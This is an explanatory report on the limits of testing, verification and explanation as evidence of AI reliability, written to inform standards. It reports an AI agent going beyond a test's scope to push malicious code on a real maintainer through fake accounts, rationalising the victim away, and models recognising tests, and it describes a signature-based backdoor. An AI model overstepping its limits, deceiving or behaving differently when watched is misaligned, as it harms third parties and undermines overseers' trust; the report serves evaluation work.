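Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, though the direction of the correction is certain. A clean run also gives no information about ρ, because without any failures the assessor can't see whether they would have clustered. The assessor has to estimate ρ from earlier versions or similar models that did fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address this by treating the chance of one failure directly following another as a second unknown. The assessor then states how confident they are that the tests are correlated.

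A language model can answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes failed when researchers repeated a fixed prompt. In its calibration phase, the failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. One good answer is therefore not enough to show how a model handles a prompt, and 30 good answers to the same prompt do not show how it would handle 30 different ones.

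Published results do not always distinguish between the share of prompts that produce harmful responses and the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number that were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble, but not how often users would receive a harmful response.

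### A system that changes

Test results apply to the version that testers ran. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this an explicit condition for using the results to support a reliability claim. A developer who retrains a model after 3,000 clean tests has, strictly speaking, no clean tests of the retrained model. The same problem arises when the developer changes the model's instructions or gives it new software tools.

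Each time a developer repairs a failure and tests again, the system gets another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a developer produces ten versions, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, and runs 2,995 tests on every version. Each version has a 5% chance of passing them all, so the chance that at least one does is 40%. If the developer reports only the successful run, the claim of 95% confidence is false. A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to report every attempt, or to run more tests after each failure.

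Some methods apply evidence from one version of a system to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that uses a self-driving car's record before a change to support claims about it afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is easier to justify for a replaced brake sensor than for a retrained network, which may have got worse at something nobody retested.

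Developers also need to decide when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The classic approach, the Good-Turing estimator, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 20 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, about 2% of future sessions should show a new kind. But a developer who recalculates after every session and stops as soon as the estimate is low enough is likely to stop when it is low by chance.

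The new method allows for this constant checking. It works like a series of bets that the next session will contain no new kind of failure. If new kinds were still common, a gambler making these bets would be unlikely ever to win much, so large winnings are evidence that new kinds have become rare.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agent sessions, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. That is a weak guarantee for so many sessions, and it does not limit how serious a new failure might be.

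### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers were debating these limits long before developers proposed neural networks for safety functions. An often-quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

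If an assessor begins with no opinion about a program and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the assessor can conclude that its chance of running for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of observation without failure, or about 114,000 years.

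Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy of it would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

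Repairing faults during testing does not close the gap, because the faults that cause errors most often appear first and each later repair improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli applied a standard model of fault discovery and repair to an experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

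Road vehicles have a more modest target. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Real cars will eventually be involved in deaths, and measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would support a claim about those.

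Regulators have responded to these limits in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini report that the guidance for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could confirm one with enough confidence, and relied on good development practice instead. The British nuclear industry's guidelines did not allow a safety case to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plant designers had to get any further protection they needed from something other than that software. This rule kept the claim within reach of testing, since about 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

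IEC 61508 is less consistent. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

Many AI systems are easier to test than an aircraft. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but run quickly in tests. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their billion-to-one target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. They saw little use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second. Software that screens job applications or reads X-rays fits the exception better, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million tests of such a system may be practical.

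Deciding whether each of the 3 million answers was right is harder. Developers often use another model as the grader, and it will miss some failures. If it catches 80% of them, 3,000 apparently clean tests support only the claim that the true failure rate is below 1 in 800. If it catches half, that limit rises to 1 in 500. Li and colleagues tested ways to correct for an unreliable grader by checking a sample of its decisions. One method cut the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of test sessions from 3,045 to 8,943.

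### Adding what the assessor already knows

An assessor usually has some opinion of a system before testing it. Bayesian methods express this prior knowledge as probabilities and update them with the test results. This can greatly reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends on the quality of the prior knowledge.

Suppose an assessor believes that a system fails either once in 1,000 uses or once in a million, and thinks the two rates equally likely. The chance that 3,000 tests all succeed is 5% at the higher rate, while success is almost certain at the lower one. If all the tests succeed, the assessor should be about 95% confident that the system fails once in a million uses.

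If the assessor had also considered a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the start, and thought all three rates equally likely, confidence in the one-in-a-million rate after the tests would be only 56%. A system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so the clean run is weak evidence against that rate. The test results are the same as before, and confidence is lower only because the assessor started with another possible rate.

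*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) addresses this weakness in a reply to Kalra and Paddock. It warns that when tests produce few or no failures, conclusions depend so heavily on the prior that choosing one for convenience could be dangerous. Its alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a limited statement that the assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that this method could reduce the required test driving to a feasible distance if confidence in the car is already fairly high.

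Littlewood and Strigini examined where such confidence could come from. A successful record with earlier products provides some, but less than one might expect. If ten products made by the same method all met their target, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so. An assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours without failing must have more or less believed it before the test began.

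In other fields, strong prior confidence comes mainly from knowing how the product works. Engineers use a well-tested theory, build in a margin against known stresses, keep the design simple and change it in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini found that these practices give less confidence in software, partly because a program has no equivalent of a load that engineers can increase until something breaks. The practices give even less confidence in a neural network, whose developers cannot work out what a small change to the weights will do.

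Bayesian methods let assessors do less testing if they understand why a system works, but the methods do not provide that understanding. Without it, assessors can still get justified confidence from components around the neural network, such as a light barrier with a known failure rate.

### Flaws that no amount of querying can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that testers will miss some flaws however cleverly they choose their questions. These flaws are backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone builds into a model and can trigger at will. A dishonest contractor might train a bank's credit model to approve any application that contains a secret signal.

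The proof relies on digital signatures, which websites use to show that they are genuine. The holder of a secret key can attach a code to a message. Anyone can check that the code matches the message, but nobody without the key can produce a matching code in any practical amount of time.

The contractor adds a small signature checker to the honest model. The checker treats some unimportant details of the application, such as the last digits of several amounts, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the altered model approves the loan. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the honest model. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. If the signature is 256 bits long, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

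The theorem depends on the assumption that secure digital signatures exist. Cryptographers have not proved this, but much of internet security relies on it. The theorem applies to testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who inspected this model's internal calculations might notice the signature checker. But for some simpler kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and training data, under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

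The zero-failure bound remains correct for the backdoored credit model, since ordinary applicants will practically never trigger the backdoor. But a low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't protect against people with the key, such as the contractor's accomplices, who can trigger it every time. The theorem is a reason for standards to include requirements on who trains a model and who can alter it, since tests of the finished product can't replace them. It does not show that ordinary training produces such flaws by accident.

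### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that no tester would try. The stability proof described earlier did this on a small scale, showing that no permitted change to two pixels could hide a person. Tools can also check whether an output stays within fixed limits and whether a network that controls a machine can ever steer it into a forbidden state.

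*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of experimental networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. It proved, for example, that a network's score for "clear of conflict" stayed within a fixed limit for every combination of distance, angle and speed in which the other aircraft was distant and much slower.

Each of those networks had only five inputs and 300 hidden units. Every unit behaves in one of two ways depending on its input, so the number of possible combinations can double with each added unit. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. In practice, tools avoid most of the combinations, and later ones handle much larger networks, but large language models have billions of weights.

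The other obstacle is stating the property to prove, and faster tools would not remove it. A program can check that a speed stays below 2 metres per second, but "the output is not harmful" has no comparable definition. A description of how a poison works may be appropriate for a doctor but dangerous for someone else, and careful people may disagree about a borderline answer. A developer could train a second network to detect harm and prove that the first never produces anything the second would flag, but every mistake in the second network would carry over into the proof.

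The set of inputs is also difficult to define. A stability proof for images can cover every pixel change up to a set limit, but no equivalent limit covers all the ways of asking for the same thing in English, let alone in other languages or in code.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may not match reality. A proof about small pixel changes holds even if the camera points at the wrong part of the press.

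Developers can avoid some of these problems by proving properties of the conventional software around a model, such as the robot arm's speed monitor described earlier. They may also be able to prove that an AI agent cannot open files outside one folder. These proofs can rule out some kinds of damage, but they do not show that the model's advice, or the text it writes inside that folder, is safe.

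## Whether test results predict behaviour outside the test

A statistical bound on a failure rate holds only if the system behaves in use as it did in the test. Researchers can check this by changing the test's inputs, scoring or setting to see whether the result still holds. Some of the first clear warnings that test results may not carry over to use came from work on image classifiers.

### Shortcuts that ordinary test sets did not reveal

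Developers usually train a network on most of a collection of labelled examples and test it on the rest. Any pattern that happens to accompany the right answer throughout the collection will help the network in both training and testing. If almost every cow in the collection stands on grass, a network that detects grass will score well on cows. Researchers call reliance on such patterns shortcut learning.

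In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested networks that recognise animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. The networks did well at the locations they had trained on and poorly at new ones. The researchers found this by keeping all pictures from some locations out of the training set. If they had split the pictures at random, most locations would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and the test results would not have predicted the poor performance at new locations.

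In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture. They found changes too faint for people to see, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. Researchers now call pictures altered in this way adversarial examples. A test on randomly chosen photographs will almost never include one.

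Models that work with text take shortcuts too. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, cite models that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a". They also imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on six requests, three of them dangerous. The dangerous ones all happen to contain the word "help", so a toy that refuses any request containing that word gets a perfect score, but it may still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without saying "help".

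Stanovsky and colleagues argue that a test predicts later behaviour only if a causal theory connects the two. For example, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces are smaller. Stanovsky and colleagues see no such theory for neural networks, and conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. Their toy example proves that a system can score perfectly while following a bad rule, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

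### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the property in its name, such as "reasoning" or "safety".

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The team used keywords, a language model and manual screening to narrow down 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, then divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

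The choice of tasks can undermine a benchmark in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Reviewers judged benchmarks by their papers, and a poorly documented benchmark may still predict behaviour well. The judgements were also difficult to make. On 46 papers that reviewers assessed twice, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

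Another approach is to compare benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Benchmarks for the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

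Capability benchmarks mostly agreed, so closely that "reasoning" and "knowledge" were hard to tell apart. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, and many correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. If a standard required a provider to "test for bias" without naming a benchmark, the provider could choose one on which its model ranked well. Desai and colleagues say "bias" may cover several unrelated faults, so they do not treat the disagreement as proof that the benchmarks are poor. If it does cover several, a committee would have to specify which fault it meant.

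The bias benchmark BBQ asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

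The scoring method also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a stored label, and free answers graded by another model. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Even a carefully built benchmark can stop being a good measure. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, became a common measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024. Three experts had checked each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults, mostly in the automatic tests, which failed correct solutions. One test required a specific function name that the problem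 description did not mention.

About 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also prompted three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to recall the problems. All three reproduced the original fix or specific details for some of them, which indicates that they had been trained on this material. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

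### The same test in another laboratory

Governments' AI institutes have begun to test AI systems jointly. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an international joint test of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. It said the aim was to improve the methods for such evaluations. When the international network of institutes met in Seoul a year later, it was still working on best practice and open questions in measurement.

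Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation, on the three models and 14 benchmarks the two had in common. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and Desai and colleagues' did not, which affected how the models formatted their answers. These four benchmarks accepted a free-form answer only if it exactly matched a stored label, so a correct answer in the wrong format counted as an error.

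Even a rank correlation of 0.74 is weak evidence of agreement when only three models are being ranked. Two laboratories would average 0.75 if they ranked the models identically on half the benchmarks and swapped two neighbouring models on the other half. At a minimum, a standard would have to specify the prompt and the answer format as well as the questions.

### Changes of wording and budget

Even when testers fix the prompt, their other choices can affect the results. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. AISI also found that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

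*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewording requests affects refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of 97 harmful or sensitive requests taken from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The researchers then altered the requests in seven ways and ran the resulting 1,836 variants on both models. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but supplied a list when the reworded request named another group. It supplied a list again in four repeat runs.

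Automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original and seemed to comply with the variant. People who checked these cases confirmed only 19. In the rest, the rewording had removed the harmful intent or the model had not complied. A laboratory that relied on the graders alone would have reported about 16 times as many failures as people confirmed. The 19 may be an undercount, because people checked only the flagged cases.

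### The replays of a real incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test at AISI that produced a failure the test had not been designed to detect. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

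In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated public software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. Network monitoring revealed the problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

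In October, AISI (2026) summarised its research into the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run from the point where the model was about to submit the code.

During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers edited the summary, first replacing misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. A simulator supplied the responses, so nothing reached the outside world. The researchers also gave models the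 same summaries and asked them directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

Mythos 5's answers improved as the information accumulated. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions.

The attack rate fell sharply when the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Evidence about the victim had not changed the rate. The test may understate the effect of the prohibition, since a developer would normally put such an instruction in the main prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

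Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model with no gap in either comparison, because it never continued the attack.

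Mythos 5 would have passed a safety test made up of questions in the same situations where it went on to attack. A model's answers can also be consistent with its conduct but wrong, as in a separate incident in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's machine during a test. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that, when Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it never answered that the target was likely to be an unrelated third party.

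Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models used to justify the belief that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human developers keep such a file. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped a model finish its task, but they lacked the training details needed to check this.

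To find out whether the incident was isolated, they built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a legitimate task, which puts pressure on a model to try something else. The resulting rates therefore do not apply to ordinary use.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
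|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

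The last two models have the same score, but their written reasoning differs. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier. An assessor who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer either model. The reasons are less certain than the scores, since they come from the models' own reasoning and some runs gave a mixture of them. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because three-quarters of its runs hit a length limit before the end. The grader was Opus 5, which was also one of the models tested.

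### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less useful if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which has made reliable testing before release harder. Test environments can reveal a lot to a model. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed environments had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

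In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test (one that checks whether a model respects its limits) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so much more often, and they also attacked rarely or never. The fall in attacks from 60% to almost zero could mean that the newer models are safer, that they are better at recognising a test, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack would at best support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and only if it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

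Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results it was receiving as fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would not do to real people. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident.

Models sometimes mistake real surroundings for a simulation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol gives a rate of 0.76% for such reasoning in the company's internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues, who cite the card, therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised that it is being tested.

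### A failure outside every existing test

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

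The researchers then used similar code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the flawed code alone could not have caused it. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when given a trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

An assessor checking a fine-tuned programming model would naturally retest its programming, but before this experiment there was little reason to retest its views on humanity.

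### Where test scores did carry over

Test scores can still be useful despite these results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the ImageNet image benchmark by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one.

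In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues also found that, for a wide range of models, accuracy under the old conditions was a good predictor of accuracy when conditions really changed, for example with pictures from wildlife cameras at new locations. The relationship was weaker in some other cases, including one involving images of human tissue.

This is evidence against the strongest claim of Stanovsky and colleagues, since scores can be informative without a causal theory. But the scores were better at predicting which model would do best than how well it would do. A hospital choosing between two products can use such a ranking. A standard with a pass mark of 95% also depends on the score itself holding outside the test, and a drop of 11 points would make the pass mark very misleading.

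There is less evidence that safety tests of language models predict behaviour outside the test. Mythos 5 had the highest attack rate in AISI's scenarios and the most serious conduct in the real incident. However, the researchers built the scenarios after the incident and modelled them on it, so the result was not a prediction.

### Tests written from the maker's own claims

Testers usually start with a benchmark, but Moshood and colleagues started with the companies' claims. They read the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the safety documents that accompany a release, and found 56 safety claims in three areas, including self-harm and bias. Outsiders could test 29 of these by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned a model's internal workings or evaluations that outsiders could not repeat.

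SORRY-Bench covers the same general subjects as the 29 testable claims, but it contained relevant prompts for only 17 of them. Refusal was the right behaviour to look for in nine of those 17 claims, and the 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine.

This restores part of the trace from requirement to test that functional safety engineers rely on. An assessor can see that 12 testable claims have no test. But linking a prompt to a claim takes judgement. The researchers counted the list of slurs against a claim about a benchmark of ambiguous questions, because the claim ended with the statement that the model did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it meant only that benchmark.

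Companies could also protect themselves by making weaker claims. One claim in the documents was that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, which no single harmful answer can contradict. A standard that relied on this method would have to specify the form of the claims, including the kinds of input they cover and the failure rate they allow.

### What a standard could require of a test

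A committee could adopt several requirements on this evidence without waiting for anyone to explain how neural networks work:

- The provider defines the property it is testing, links each safety claim to specific test items and lists the claims that have none.
- Test items come from a defined range of situations, and some whole categories, such as locations or user groups, stay out of the training data.
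- The assessor keeps some items secret, replaces them regularly and checks whether the model can recite the published ones.
- The test method fixes the prompt layout, the scoring and the computing budget, and the report gives results for reworded prompts and larger budgets as well.
- People check a sample of the automatic grader's decisions, both passes and failures.
- At least two laboratories run the test on the same models before it enters the standard, and they publish how far their results differ.
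- For agents, assessors watch what the system does during a long task, including its network traffic, and do not accept its answers to questions as a substitute.
- After any fine-tuning, the provider repeats the broad safety tests as well as those for the function it changed.

Most of these are ordinary good measurement practice, and a committee could write them so that an inspector can verify them. They would add cost, especially the human checking and the secret items.

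A requirement covering evaluation awareness is harder to write. A standard could make the provider report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and could discount clean results when that rate is high. But an assessor would estimate the rate mainly from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which can give very different results. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but identified the evaluation as an alignment test 45% of the time when researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for. A committee would have to choose which figure to use, and neither shows whether recognising the test changed what the model did.

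## Whether explanation methods are reliable enough to be required

Many of the problems with testing would shrink if an assessor could see why a model gives its answers. An assessor who knew that a classifier relied on grass to recognise cows could predict, without collecting test photographs, that it would have trouble with a cow on a beach. A committee might therefore want to require an explanation of the system's behaviour alongside the test results, or in place of some of them. Two documents meant to standardise explanation have already been published.

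### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a standard published by the international engineering association IEEE, offers "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, including self-driving cars, care robots and chatbots (IEEE, 2021). Its general principle is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The standard was partly a response to road accidents. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, data recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why.

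Some of the drafters, Winfield, Booth and colleagues, in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft shortly before publication. It has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels for robots look like this for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
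| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For safety certifiers, the lowest level is documentation of how the maker verified and validated the system. Higher levels may require source code, test materials and details of where the training data came from.

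In every case the assessor decides whether the required feature is demonstrably present. This makes the levels easy to verify, and two assessors should usually agree. It also makes the minimum very low, because a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual could be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to state only that a robot complies, and want makers to report a level for each group.

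The harder problem is that a robot can have the required explanation feature and still give false explanations. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of the behaviour, but an assessor who presses the "why" button learns only that the robot gives an answer. If the robot runs on hand-written rules, an engineer can check that answer against the code. For example, if it reports that it returned to its charger because the battery fell below 10%, the engineer can look for the line that implements that rule. A neural network has no such line, and the draft gives no other way to establish the true cause.

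The drafters knew this and singled out neural networks as an acute difficulty. They debated whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part and still not understand what the parts do together. They also worried that an explanation, unlike a raw log, adds the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. They deliberately set user levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art to push designers further. In their view, a low score for a learning system is still useful because it shows how far the system falls short.

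### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and what counts as an explanation

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification on explainability, describes the available methods, the people who might want an explanation, and how to match the two over a system's life. Its stated scope is description and guidance, so it does not provide a test that a system can fail.

The definitions matter most to an assessor. An explanation expresses either a rationale or a justification in a form people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification gives information sufficient to reach the decision, without assuming which causes affected it. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, and her income is also too low for the loan, "Your income is too low" is a good justification even though income played no part in the decision.

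ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is sensible, because a rejected applicant mostly wants to know what she could change, and a faithful account of several million weights would not help her. But an assessor predicting how the model will treat next year's applicants needs to know what actually caused the decision.

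The specification does define one measurable property, "behavioural accuracy", which is the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes. An assessor could give people the bank's explanation, ask them to predict the model's decisions on 100 new applications, and count the correct predictions. The definition sets no minimum, and even a high count can mislead. If nearly everyone in the rejected postcodes has a low income, people using the income explanation might predict 93 of the 100 decisions correctly. The explanation would then fail as soon as wealthier people moved in, although an explanation ought to help with such changes.

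The ISO/IEC committee was aware that explanations can persuade people of false things. Its March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has an annex on concerns and limitations, with headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

### Saliency maps and randomised networks

Two experiments did much to damage confidence in the early explanation methods. Both are several years old, and researchers have since developed very different methods, but the experiments show how a wrong explanation can look right.

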